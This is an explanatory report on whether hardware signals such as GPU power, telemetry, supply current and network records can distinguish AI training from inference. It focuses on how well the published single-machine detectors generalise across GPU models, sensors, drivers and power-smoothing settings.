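# How far hardware-based detection of AI training generalises across clusters, chip makers and shared serving

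## What does a training run look like to the hardware, and who wants to detect it?

Hardware-based detection of AI training means working out what computer chips are doing without reading the software or data on them. It relies on signals such as the electricity a chip draws, the temperature and memory use it reports, or the traffic between machines. The aim is to distinguish a training run, which repeatedly updates an AI model's numerical weights, from inference, which uses a finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Usually, an operator runs the hardware and an outside verifier wants to check what the operator runs on it.

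Interest in detecting training runs comes mostly from proposals to regulate or limit the training of very large models, which uses tens of thousands of chips at once. But researchers have built and tested most detectors on one graphics processor (GPU) or one server with up to eight GPUs, all made by NVIDIA. How much of that work carries over depends on which parts of the training computation leave a trace, and where.

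### One step of training

Training proceeds in steps, each on a small batch of data. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the sequence on a large cluster, meaning many servers (nodes) on a common network. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its share of the batch through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to compute gradients, which measure how a change in each weight would alter the error. The GPUs then exchange their gradients, typically through an "all-reduce", which sums or averages them and gives every GPU the same result. The optimizer update uses that result to change the weights. No GPU can start the next step until all have finished exchanging gradients.

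The phases draw very different amounts of power. During the forward and backward passes, the arithmetic units run at or near full utilisation and the GPU draws close to its rated maximum. During the exchange, those units mostly wait, and power can fall nearly to the idle level. For NVIDIA's H100, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the two levels at 700 watts and about 100 watts. Since the GPUs move in lockstep, their drops add up. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. In production data, Choukse and colleagues found most of the oscillation between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. The rate at which steps repeat, called the iteration cadence, is often about one step per second in large runs. Engineers can shorten the quiet phase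 by overlapping part of the exchange with computation, but most jobs of this kind still pause noticeably at the end of each step.

The optimizer update performs only a few operations per weight, but it has to read and rewrite every weight it trains, usually along with running averages that the optimizer keeps. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expected memory bandwidth to limit this phase and make it quieter than the others. In their recordings of a single GPU, the update distinguished training more clearly than any other phase. A single GPU doesn't exchange gradients with other GPUs, so the dip that reveals training on one chip comes largely from a different phase than the dip that reveals it across a large cluster. A detector that relies on one of these dips won't necessarily work on the other.

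Real runs complicate this pattern. With gradient accumulation, a GPU performs several forward and backward passes before each update. The job also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model on disk. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power every tenth of a second while fine-tuning existing models (training them further) on four GPUs at a time. The forward pass appeared as a short interval of high power, the backward pass as a longer and more variable one, and each checkpoint as a drop to a low plateau. Such a pattern over time is called a workload's power signature.

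### Prefill and decode

Inference uses only the forward pass, which a language model runs in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill it reads the whole prompt, processing many tokens (word fragments) in parallel. In decode it generates the answer one token at a time for each request, and for each token the hardware must fetch the model's weights again, along with a growing store of intermediate results. Wang and colleagues found in their measurements that prefill draws high power in a brief burst and is limited by computing speed, while decode draws less power for longer and is limited by memory speed.

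Prefill is much the same calculation as a training step's forward pass, and decode depends on memory, as the optimizer update does. Inference has no backward pass, gradient exchange or optimizer update, so it also lacks the fixed order in which a training step runs.

Power draw from serving can also rise and fall with a regular period. This happens when a server handles a constant number of requests that start together and have similar lengths, because they also finish together and new ones replace them together. Wang and colleagues observed this under controlled load. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead assume that requests to a busy service join and leave at every step, so decode power is spread over a broad band with no steady frequency. Traffic to a public chatbot probably resembles the second case, while a company processing a large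 batch of similar documents may come closer to the first.

### Three times the arithmetic

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference because it adds a backward pass through the model. Most of a language model consists of linear layers, each of which multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get an output *y = Wx*. If *W* holds *P* weights, one token requires *P* multiplications and about as many additions, or 2*P* operations. The backward pass receives the gradient *g* of the error with respect to *y* and computes two products of the same size: *Wᵀg*, which it passes to the previous layer, and *gxᵀ*, which determines how the weights change. These products take another 4*P* operations. Training therefore takes 6*P* operations per token, compared with 2*P* for inference. These totals exclude the attention mechanism, whose computation depends on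 the length of the text, and the weight update, which takes little arithmetic when each batch holds many tokens.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat the extra computation of the backward pass as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training. The constraint is real, since training on a trillion tokens takes more computation than serving a trillion. But total computation and total energy depend on the number of tokens as well as the amount used per token, so a verifier who measures only these totals cannot tell training from serving a larger number of tokens. By the formula above, 10²⁵ operations would train a model with 70 billion weights on roughly 24 trillion tokens, or serve roughly 71 trillion.

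The level of power doesn't reliably identify training either. Wang and colleagues found that heavier work raises a GPU's power only until the chip nears its limit, after which the work takes longer instead. A verifier with a trustworthy count of the tokens served could check whether the chips did more computation than serving those tokens required. Without that count, detection has to rely on how the signal changes over time, or on several signals together.

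### Four places to observe

The nearest source is the chip itself. NVIDIA's GPUs report telemetry, such as utilisation, memory use, temperature and power, through a software interface called NVML (NVIDIA Management Library). Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these values once a second. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which at least one program was executing, over a period of between a sixth of a second and one second. A chip kept constantly busy by one small program would therefore register 100%. Power readings refresh about ten times a second on NVIDIA hardware, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external measuring tool. One of the standard power readings is an average over a full second, which *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found too slow to resolve short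 stretches of decode. At one reading per second, a step that lasts a second yields only one reading, so a detector cannot separate the phases within it and has to use averages and correlations over many readings.

A cloud provider that monitors a tenant controls the telemetry, because it can read the counters itself. If the hardware's operator is the one under suspicion, the readings pass through that operator's software, which could fake them or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. The method then needs protection against false readings built into the hardware.

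A current probe, a coil that the verifier clamps around a GPU's supply cable, avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp used one to make five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. Most of the useful signal for AI work was below about 20,000 cycles per second, so a cheaper instrument may be enough. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, sampled about 200,000 times a second. The probe in both experiments captures fluctuations in fine detail but does not respond to steady current, so it misses the average power that NVML reports. The verifier owns the probe but needs physical access to the machine and some assurance that nobody tampers with the device, and each probe covers only one GPU.

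Further out, a power meter on a rack or on the whole facility records the total power of everything behind it. Kimpson and colleagues expect realistic meters of this kind to take around ten samples a second, far too few to show an individual optimizer update. Their simulations suggest that two samples a second are enough to follow the iteration cadence, provided each reading averages over no more than half a second. The meter can sit outside the operator's control, and existing sites could add one. But it also responds to loads other than training that have a similar cycle. An activity that imitates training in this way, or an effect that hides training, is called a confounder.

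The network is the fourth place. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, built a tool for a commercial training platform that uses only the records of its network switches: which address sent data to which, when, how much and for how long. GPUs in one job communicate only with each other, and each step ends with a burst of gradient traffic, so about a minute of records is enough to group GPUs into jobs and mark out their steps. Traffic inside a single server never reaches the switches, so a run that fits in one server would leave no such trace. Because the platform already hosts training jobs, the results show that the tool can separate one training job from another, but they give little evidence that it can tell training from inference.

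On that platform the provider holds the switch records. For agreements between states, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers network taps, which are devices acceptable to both sides that would intercept data between chips. A tap can reveal far more than timing, including the content of the computation, which creates a secrecy problem. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes giving the verifier only cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself for later spot checks in a secure environment.

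### Who would use a detector

Cloud providers could start detecting training soonest, since they already collect much of the data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers should keep records on large customers and verify some of their activities, including whether a workload is training or inference. A regulator could then rely on the provider, much as financial regulators rely on banks to identify their clients. When the provider and the AI developer are the same company, or closely tied, the regulator would want its own evidence.

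Existing law does not require hardware-based detection of training. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until the government rescinded it in January 2025. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed all three and found that each depended on figures reported by the companies, with no independent technical check. A detector could show that an undeclared run had taken place, but showing that the run had crossed a threshold would also require an estimate of its total computation.

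In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules on remote access to chips, as Euronews reported in *US clamps down on chip 'loophole' in foreign access to advanced chips* (2026). *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*, from the news aggregator V³ Aware, describes an identification rule for overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Such rules concern who uses the chips. Workload detection would be one possible tool for the separate task of finding out what those users run.

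The most demanding use, verifying an agreement between rival states to limit training, is still hypothetical. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by US, Chinese and other researchers, that verification would give each country more confidence that the other was keeping its commitments. Under an agreement that banned large training runs but allowed inference, data centres could stay open only if someone could tell the two apart. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because verification tools are not ready.

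People disagree about how useful it would be to tell training from inference. Cankaya expects that this alone will not be enough to stop a determined state, since many plausible rules concern which model runs and for what purpose. This seems right for an agreement with detailed rules on deployment, but for a simple limit on training, the distinction is a large part of what the verifier needs to know.

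### What it means to generalise

In all of these uses, the detector will have to work on hardware different from its designers'. Kimpson compares two designs. A classifier learns from labelled examples of training and other work. The verifier usually records these examples on its own chips, so the classifier must then transfer to the operator's chips. A signature check learns only from recordings of permitted work, made on the operator's machines, and flags anything that differs from them. This avoids the transfer between chips but requires temporary access to the operator's hardware and trust in the recordings. The signatures must still hold on later days and as workloads change.

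A detector classifies one short stretch of signal, called a window, at a time. Its detection rate is the share of windows recorded during AI training that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other windows that it flags. It generalises to a new setting if both rates remain acceptable there. Designers usually check this with a held-out test, in which they leave a whole category, such as one GPU model, out of the data used to build the detector. Any difference between those data and the data the detector receives in use is a distribution shift. In training detection, this shift can occur along five axes.

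- GPU model. Wang and colleagues found shorter and more regular steps on the H100 and H200 than on earlier NVIDIA chips, with higher power and steeper changes.
- Workload and day. Some forms of fine-tuning update only a small fraction of the weights and leave a much briefer trace. The same job also varies: Kimpson and colleagues cite slowdowns of tens of percent from overheating chips or congested links, lasting from tens of seconds to hours.
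- Chip maker. NVML exists only for NVIDIA hardware, and other makers' chips report different counters.
- Number of nodes. With more machines, gradients have to cross the network, and the pause for that exchange becomes a larger part of the signal.
- Shared use. In multi-tenant serving, many customers' requests or jobs run on the same hardware. Choukse and colleagues noted in 2025 that NVIDIA's GPUs had no power or activity counters for individual processes, so readings from a shared chip mix everything running on it.

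A shared cluster of another maker's chips differs from a single NVIDIA GPU on a test bench along all five axes at once. A detector that passes a held-out test on each axis separately might still fail when all five change together.

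## What has been shown on single machines?

Before anyone applied the idea to AI governance, supercomputer centres tried to recognise programs from their electricity use, partly to catch users who were mining cryptocurrency. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, put one power sensor on a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the power draw of scientific benchmark programs, none of which involved AI. Their classifier recognised six of ten programs well, including three without error. But it identified only 3% of the samples of one program whose power draw had no distinctive pattern, and its accuracy fell when they simulated several jobs sharing the rack. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the approach on a single IBM server, using only its ordinary processors. They measured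 success by macro-F1, a score that counts both missed and false identifications and gives every category equal weight. The score was 98% for six benchmark programs, but 85% for another version of those programs run with varying numbers of parallel threads. Accuracy improved when they treated each thread count as a separate category, which suggests that the size of a job changes its power signature.

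Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) moved on to GPUs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They released readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on NVIDIA's V100 and invited others to identify, from one minute of data, which of 26 neural network designs each job used. Their best classifier was right 93% of the time with a minute from the middle of a job and 83% with one from the start, probably because many jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. All the labelled jobs were AI training, so the challenge did not test whether a classifier can tell training from other work. Heim and colleagues reviewed this research in 2024 and warned that it may not represent the largest AI workloads in real data centres. The researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use, and had tried few hardware configurations and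 job sizes. Heim and colleagues added that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false positive means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Nine readings from nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari went some way towards meeting the objection about hardware. They recorded nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre GPU, either alone or in servers with up to eight GPUs. Their 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in all, so an average run lasted just under three minutes. The nine NVML values that they read each second cover:

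- how busy the GPU and its memory were (two readings)
- the amount of memory in use
- power and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- traffic in each direction over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a GPU and the rest of its computer.

Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the GPU. An earlier method, which relied on NVIDIA's detailed profiling tool, added 1,200–5,300% to running time, according to Rahman and Tajdari. They also compared the power reported by NVML on one desktop GPU with readings from a smart plug at the wall. Over 13 undisguised workloads, each extra watt reported by NVML corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the plug. The power readings were therefore reasonably accurate on that machine, where nobody had tampered with the software.

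The detector divides each run into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 features from the readings in each window. Most are summary statistics such as the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, with 13 for each of the nine readings. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles itself 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. Others describe how memory use grows and levels off, or how often the GPU switches between busy and idle.

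A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees (here 400), then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the power varies by more than a certain amount. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their answers. Rahman and Tajdari use two forests in turn. The first separates machine learning from other work, and the second classifies the machine learning as training or inference.

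The runs were split into five groups, and the detector was fitted to four and tested on the fifth, with each group serving once as the test. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. When the windows were shortened to five seconds, accuracy was still 98.15%. A five-second window contains only five readings, too few to show much of a repeating pattern, so the detector probably relies more on simple averages and variation than on the rhythm of training steps.

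All the windows from one run stayed in the same group, so the detector was never tested on a run that was partly in its training data. However, that data could include other runs of the same program. The 98.2% therefore mainly measures how well the detector recognises new runs of familiar programs, although it also did well in a separate test on GPU models left out of its training data. The false-positive rate depends on the mix of non-training work. About a third of the non-training runs were not AI at all, and some were idle GPUs. A cloud provider with more inference, or different kinds of inference, could get a higher or lower rate from the same detector.

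Rahman and Tajdari's claim that their classifier learned to recognise NVLink traffic goes further than their data allow. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs, which GPUs in one server use to exchange gradients and weights when they train a model together. The classifier's nine readings include PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic, which Rahman and Tajdari list among the signals that a fuller monitor could add. Any recognition must therefore be indirect, for example through changes in power or utilisation while the GPUs wait for one another. A detector that has learned these side effects from NVIDIA's readings may not work on other hardware, whereas one that measured the exchange itself might work on any chips that train in the same way.

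### Five seconds of current from one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp instead recorded a single signal, the supply current of one NVIDIA H200, in very fine detail. Their 930 five-second recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 non-AI workloads. They recorded every model ten times in each of four modes, which were inference, full fine-tuning, fine-tuning with gradient accumulation, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They reloaded the model each time so that traces of the previous job could not help the detector.

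The two collections differ a good deal in what they contain.

| Type of work | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 runs: 180 ordinary training, 224 spread over several GPUs, 42 LoRA, 421 deliberately disguised | 510 recordings: 170 full fine-tuning, 170 gradient accumulation, 170 LoRA |
| Inference | 352 runs: 264 language models, 49 image classification, 39 other, such as speech recognition | 170 recordings of language models, with prefill only |
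| Other | 185 runs: 65 scientific computing, 36 cryptocurrency mining, 36 rendering or video, 34 idle, 14 miscellaneous | 250 recordings: an idle GPU and 24 small programs, such as sorting or copying memory |

The probe does not respond to anything slower than 34 cycles per second, and a training step can last a second or more, so the detector recovers the pattern of steps from the strength of faster fluctuations. It measures their strength in each two-millisecond slice, which gives an envelope that rises and falls as the GPU moves between phases. Eight of the detector's 30 features describe this envelope, including how often it repeats and how much of the window is quiet. The other 22 describe how the signal's energy is spread over different frequencies. As in the telemetry study, one random forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference.

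Gargiulo and Kulp tested the detector on language models left out of its training data. It correctly classified 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI, with a macro-F1 of 0.955. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. When they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still about 95%. Kimpson later made 300 new recordings to the same design and got a macro-F1 of 0.933, so the result does not depend on one set of recordings. But Kimpson also used an H200, supplied by the same company, so the replication provides little evidence about other chips.

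Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% and Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% are not directly comparable. Gargiulo and Kulp count confusing inference with non-AI work as an error, even though a verifier looking for training might not care. They also test on unfamiliar models, which is harder than testing on new runs of familiar programs.

### The optimizer update as a marker

The optimizer update, the clearest mark of training in these recordings, is quieter than the forward and backward passes, and more of its energy lies at low frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp measure how far the envelope falls at its quietest point:

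dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope) ÷ (median of the envelope)

A steady signal has a dip depth near 0, and a brief, almost complete silence has one near 1. The forward and backward passes are fairly steady, so they score close to 0, while an update usually scores higher. An idle pause can also produce a deep dip, so the detector also requires more than half of the energy during the dip to lie below 10,000 cycles per second. Updates generally meet this condition, but idle periods do not because high-frequency noise dominates them.

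Gargiulo and Kulp apply this test as an extra rule after the random forests, to catch training that the second forest has labelled as inference. They chose the threshold so that the rule would add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so the absence of new false alarms there was guaranteed. The rule did add some false alarms on recordings that they had not used to choose the threshold.

Their recordings may also have made the update easier to find than it would be in practice, because they chose settings that put at least one complete update in every training recording. In the production clusters that Choukse and colleagues measured, the slowest common power cycles took about five seconds. If one cycle corresponds to one training step, a five-second window could easily miss part of an update.

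A bigger gap is the lack of decode in the inference recordings, which consist of prefill-style forward passes with the same batch size as the training runs. This allows a fair comparison between a forward pass and a full training step, but it leaves out the part of serving that, like the optimizer update, is limited by memory speed. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the detector can distinguish training from ordinary chatbot use. Kimpson's later experiments include decode, but from a model with only 168 million weights.

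### Why the second stage ignores absolute levels

A GPU's average power and memory use depend heavily on the kind of GPU and the size of the model it is running. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, these levels help separate machine learning from other work, so their first forest uses them. Their second forest leaves out the averages, extremes and percentiles of power, memory and clock speed. Otherwise it could learn, for example, that a particular power level indicates training on one GPU, when the same level indicates inference on a more powerful one. It would then do well on chips and models it had already seen and badly on others. Leaving out the levels also makes the detector harder to fool.

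Arithmetic intensity, the amount of computation per byte of data moved to or from memory, would not work as a shortcut for detecting training either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range for training.

Gargiulo and Kulp build the features in both stages from ratios, proportions and timings, leaving out absolute levels. This helps because multiplying a power signal *P(t)* by a constant *c* does not change its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), its autocorrelation or the share of energy in each frequency band. For example, if one GPU alternates between 100 and 300 watts during a job and another between 200 and 600 watts, the average and the standard deviation are both twice as large on the second GPU, so the ratio between them is the same.

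The protection is only partial, because GPUs differ in more than scale. A GPU that draws a constant extra 50 watts will have a lower coefficient of variation for the same work. A faster GPU finishes each step sooner, so the pattern repeats at a higher frequency and some of its energy moves into other bands. Such features remove one obstacle to using a detector on new hardware, but they don't guarantee that it will work there.

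It is also hard to tell how much accuracy Rahman and Tajdari's detector loses without the levels. They say they deploy the two-stage version, but they report the same 98.21% in a comparison of methods that appears to use all 166 features at once.

### When nobody can trust the readings

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the verifier can trust the GPU's reported readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp assume that the verifier can attach a probe. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider a verifier who can do neither. The verifier sends the GPU a task and measures how long it takes to return a result. Each task includes a fresh random number, so the operator cannot prepare the result in advance. If the GPU is busy with other work, the result should arrive late.

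Researchers tried four kinds of task, each stressing a different part of the chip. The first occupies many processing cores and a lot of memory by searching for an input that makes a cryptographic function produce a rare result. The second is a long calculation whose steps must be done one after another. The third multiplies large matrices, which uses the same circuits as most AI arithmetic. The fourth tests whether a large block of random data is still in the GPU's own memory by making the GPU read it in an unpredictable order.

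The search depends on luck, so the time it takes varies widely. Solution times follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean. The average time over *n* searches has a relative error of about 1/√*n*, or 10% for 100 searches, so a verifier would need many answers to notice a small slowdown. The step-by-step calculation took a much more consistent time.

The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues placed a 60-gigabyte block of data on an H100. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. A language model with 72 billion weights did not fit beside the block, so part of the block moved out of GPU memory and the answers slowed. An operator could avoid the delay by leaving the block in place, but would then have much less memory for running models. The test hardly slowed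 legitimate work because it ran only at random moments. The three other tasks ran continuously, used more power and noticeably slowed inference.

These tests show how busy a GPU is or how full its memory is, but they do not identify the workload. The competing workload in the experiments was mainly inference, and running inference on a large model can fill the memory just as training can. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and give no detection or false-positive rates. Their method might help to check that a supposedly idle GPU is idle, but it is not yet a way to detect training on a GPU that is allowed to run inference.

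### The limits of the two detectors

Rahman and Tajdari and Gargiulo and Kulp are open about how much they have left untested.

- **Number of machines:** Rahman and Tajdari never used more than one server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, and write that they have yet to establish whether their method works on other devices.
- **Chip maker:** Both teams used only NVIDIA GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari name AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon as makers of other chips that future work should cover.
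- **Type of use:** Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference for many simultaneous users. They also mention data processing and predictive analytics as common data-centre work that their collection lacks.

In both studies, detection gets worse when an operator disguises training in ways the detector was not trained on. The 98.2% figure does not cover this case, although Gargiulo and Kulp cite it as if it did.

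The new studies cover more GPU models than the research that Heim and colleagues criticised, and they separate training from inference directly. Their error rates are also lower than 5%, though a false-positive rate of 3% may still be too high for a provider that has to act on every alarm. The objection about artificial workloads still applies, because in both studies the researchers chose and ran the programs themselves, and none of the data come from a real customer's job.

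Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain easy to recognise on larger systems because the machines must communicate so much. That is plausible, but they did not directly measure communication between GPUs, even within one server. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest, based on the telemetry results on nine GPU models, that the traces of training may be robust across hardware. However, the telemetry detector uses nine slow readings, including power and memory use, while Gargiulo and Kulp's uses one fast signal that omits the steady current. If one detector works on a new GPU, that is only weak evidence that the other would too.

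## Does a detector survive a new GPU model, a new workload or a new day?

To test whether their telemetry detector works on a new GPU model, Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight of their nine NVIDIA models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this with each model left out in turn. The detector classified between 99.8% and 100% of windows correctly. (The lowest result, for the B200, is 99.80% in their table but 99.4% in their text.) For comparison, they built a separate detector for each GPU model, using four-fifths of that model's runs and testing on the rest.

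| GPU model | Built and tested on this model | Built on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 100% | 100% |
| A100, 80 GB | 100% | 100% |
| H100, 80 GB | 99.43% | 100% |
| H100 NVL | 99.52% | 100% |
| H200 | 99.73% | 100% |
| B200 | 99.55% | 99.80% |
| RTX 5090 | 97.57% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 | 99.93% | 100% |
| RTX 4050 (laptop) | 95.14% | 100% |

The detector scored no lower on any of the nine GPUs when it had never seen that GPU, and its score on the laptop chip rose from 95.1% to 100%. This is probably because it had already seen most of the same programs running on other GPUs. The 1,404 runs cover 162 workloads, or nearly nine runs per workload, and Rahman and Tajdari say only that some workloads did not run on every GPU, for reasons such as lack of memory. A detector built from the laptop's runs alone had far less data, and many of its test runs may have been programs it had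 never seen. Either disadvantage could account for its lower score.

The held-out test therefore changes the hardware but keeps the workloads familiar. Its results suggest that a new GPU model alone does little to weaken detection, at least for undisguised workloads, which appear to be the only kind tested.

Most of the missing GPUs were also closely related to at least one of the other eight. The A100 came in two versions, and the H100, H100 NVL and H200 all belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The RTX 4050 was the only GPU with no other from its generation, Ada Lovelace. Its perfect score is encouraging, but with 6 GB of memory it can run only small models. The B200, the only GPU to score below 100%, had two others from its Blackwell generation, but both were consumer cards.

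### Learning from a single GPU model

Rahman and Tajdari also trained a detector on data from each GPU model alone and tested it on every other model. Accuracy stayed above 90% when both were data-centre GPUs. It often fell below 50%, worse than chance, when the detector was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-centre one. Some of the rules the detector had learned must have favoured the wrong answer on the new GPU.

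Decision trees are prone to failing on a new GPU model because they split data at fixed values. On a laptop GPU with 6 GB of memory, a rule such as "more than 4 GB in use" might separate one kind of job from another. On an H200 with 141 GB, almost any language model takes up more than 4 GB, so the rule gives the same answer for training and inference. Some readings differ between chips but carry almost no information about the workload. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a comparison of the H100 and H200, found that the memory clock stayed at 1,593 MHz on the H100 and 3,201 MHz on the H200 at every power limit from 200 to 700 watts.

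The second forest in Rahman and Tajdari's two-stage detector leaves out such levels, so it may transfer better. But they report these transfer results for a single yes-or-no forest, not for the two-stage version.

They consider the consumer result irrelevant to governance, because a regulator can collect telemetry from many GPU models and build one detector from all of it. That is reasonable for chips already on the market, but when a new generation arrives, the regulator has data only from older ones. The consumer result shows how badly a detector can do when the new chip is unlike any it was built on. A closer test would be to build the detector on data from every generation up to Hopper and try it on Blackwell. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings would allow this test, which is harder to pass than one that leaves out a single model at a time.

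### Power sensors differ between generations

Two chips doing the same work can report different changes in power over time, because NVIDIA's built-in sensors do not all measure in the same way. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. They ran a program that switched each GPU between high and low power at a chosen rate, then worked out how often the reported figure changed and how much time each figure covered. For the GPUs they could physically access, they also compared the readings with an external meter.

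| GPUs | A new reading appears every | Each reading averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations, such as the V100 | 20 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Turing generation | 100 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| A100 | 100 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds |
| Other Ampere GPUs and Ada Lovelace, standard reading | 100 milliseconds | 1 second with most drivers |
| H100, standard reading | 100 milliseconds | 1 second |
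| H100, "instant" reading | 100 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds |

The A100's sensor measures power only a quarter of the time. Rahman and Tajdari's detector takes one reading a second, so on an A100 each power value covers only 25 milliseconds of that second. On an H100, the standard value is an average over the whole second. The A100's chip does not support this average, according to NVIDIA's manual for its monitoring command, nvidia-smi.

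This affects the features that a detector learns. Suppose that power rises and falls smoothly once every *T* seconds and that the sensor averages over *w* seconds. The reported swing is then smaller than the real one:

reported swing ÷ real swing = |sin(π*w*/*T*)| ÷ (π*w*/*T*)

For a training step of 1.1 seconds, the H100's one-second average keeps about 10% of the swing, while the A100's 25-millisecond average keeps nearly all of it. The same job would therefore seem almost steady on an H100 and highly variable on an A100. For a five-second step, the one-second average keeps about 94% of the swing, so the two sensors give nearly the same result. The coefficient of variation cancels out differences in scale between chips, but it still changes with the sensor.

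Brief readings can also produce false patterns. If a step takes 1.1 seconds and the detector reads power once a second, each reading falls slightly earlier in the step than the one before, so the readings show a cycle that repeats every 11 seconds. Yang and colleagues saw this effect, called aliasing, on an A100 when their program's power draw rose and fell at almost the same rate as the sensor updated. A detector that looks for repetition ten seconds apart, as Rahman and Tajdari's does, could mistake the false cycle for a property of the workload.

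Their held-out tests provide little evidence about this problem, because leaving out one version of the A100 still left the other in the training data. The detectors built on a single GPU model provide better evidence. Their accuracy stayed above 90% when they were moved between an A100 and a Hopper chip, whose sensors differ. The change of sensor therefore doesn't ruin the detector, although it may explain part of the loss of accuracy.

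A software update can have the same effect as new hardware. Yang and colleagues found that, until early 2023, the standard power reading on Ada Lovelace GPUs and on Ampere GPUs other than the A100 was a one-second average. Driver version 530 shortened the averaging period to 100 milliseconds, and later drivers restored the one-second average and offered the shorter one as a separate option. A detector fitted before the update would have received different power signatures afterwards from the same cards doing the same work.

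One remedy might be to use the GPU's running total of energy consumed. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* used the difference between two readings of this total as its main measure, instead of the one-second average. Dividing that difference by the elapsed time gives average power over an interval the verifier chooses. The total presumably relies on the same sensor, so it may have the same gaps on the A100.

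The accuracy of power readings also varies between individual cards. Yang and colleagues found errors of up to about 5% in most cases, or about 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU, with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer. On any one card, the error was almost perfectly proportional to the true power, so it should affect features built from ratios much less than features built from absolute power levels.

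### Readings other than power

Clock speed and data traffic readings have similar problems. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) notes that the reported processor clock is an instantaneous value. During a single sustained calculation on an H100, it ranged from about 1,200 to 1,560 MHz. Averaging over several minutes makes this noise negligible, but a 30-second window holds only 30 readings, so its highest and lowest values may be due to chance. The PCIe traffic figures cover only the past 20 milliseconds, according to NVIDIA's manual.

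Some newer products combine a GPU and a CPU in one module, but none of the nine models in the telemetry study does. Yang and colleagues tested one such module, the GH200, and found that its "instant" GPU power reading also included the CPU's power. According to NVIDIA's manual, much of the data on these modules may travel over a connection other than PCIe, so the PCIe figures may not represent it. When the operating system manages the GPU's memory as part of its own, the memory figure may stay high after a program has ended. A detector that relies on these readings would need to be tested again on such modules, even though the software reports the readings under the same names.

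Power smoothing, which NVIDIA's *5.32. Power Smoothing Information* lists for Blackwell and newer GPUs, can also change a GPU's power draw. An operator can use it to set a minimum power for the module and to limit how quickly power rises and falls. In the manual's example, a module with a 1,000-watt maximum and a 50% floor never drops below 500 watts. Power would then dip much less during the quiet phases of a training step, so a detector that works on a B200 with smoothing off may fail on the same B200 with smoothing on.

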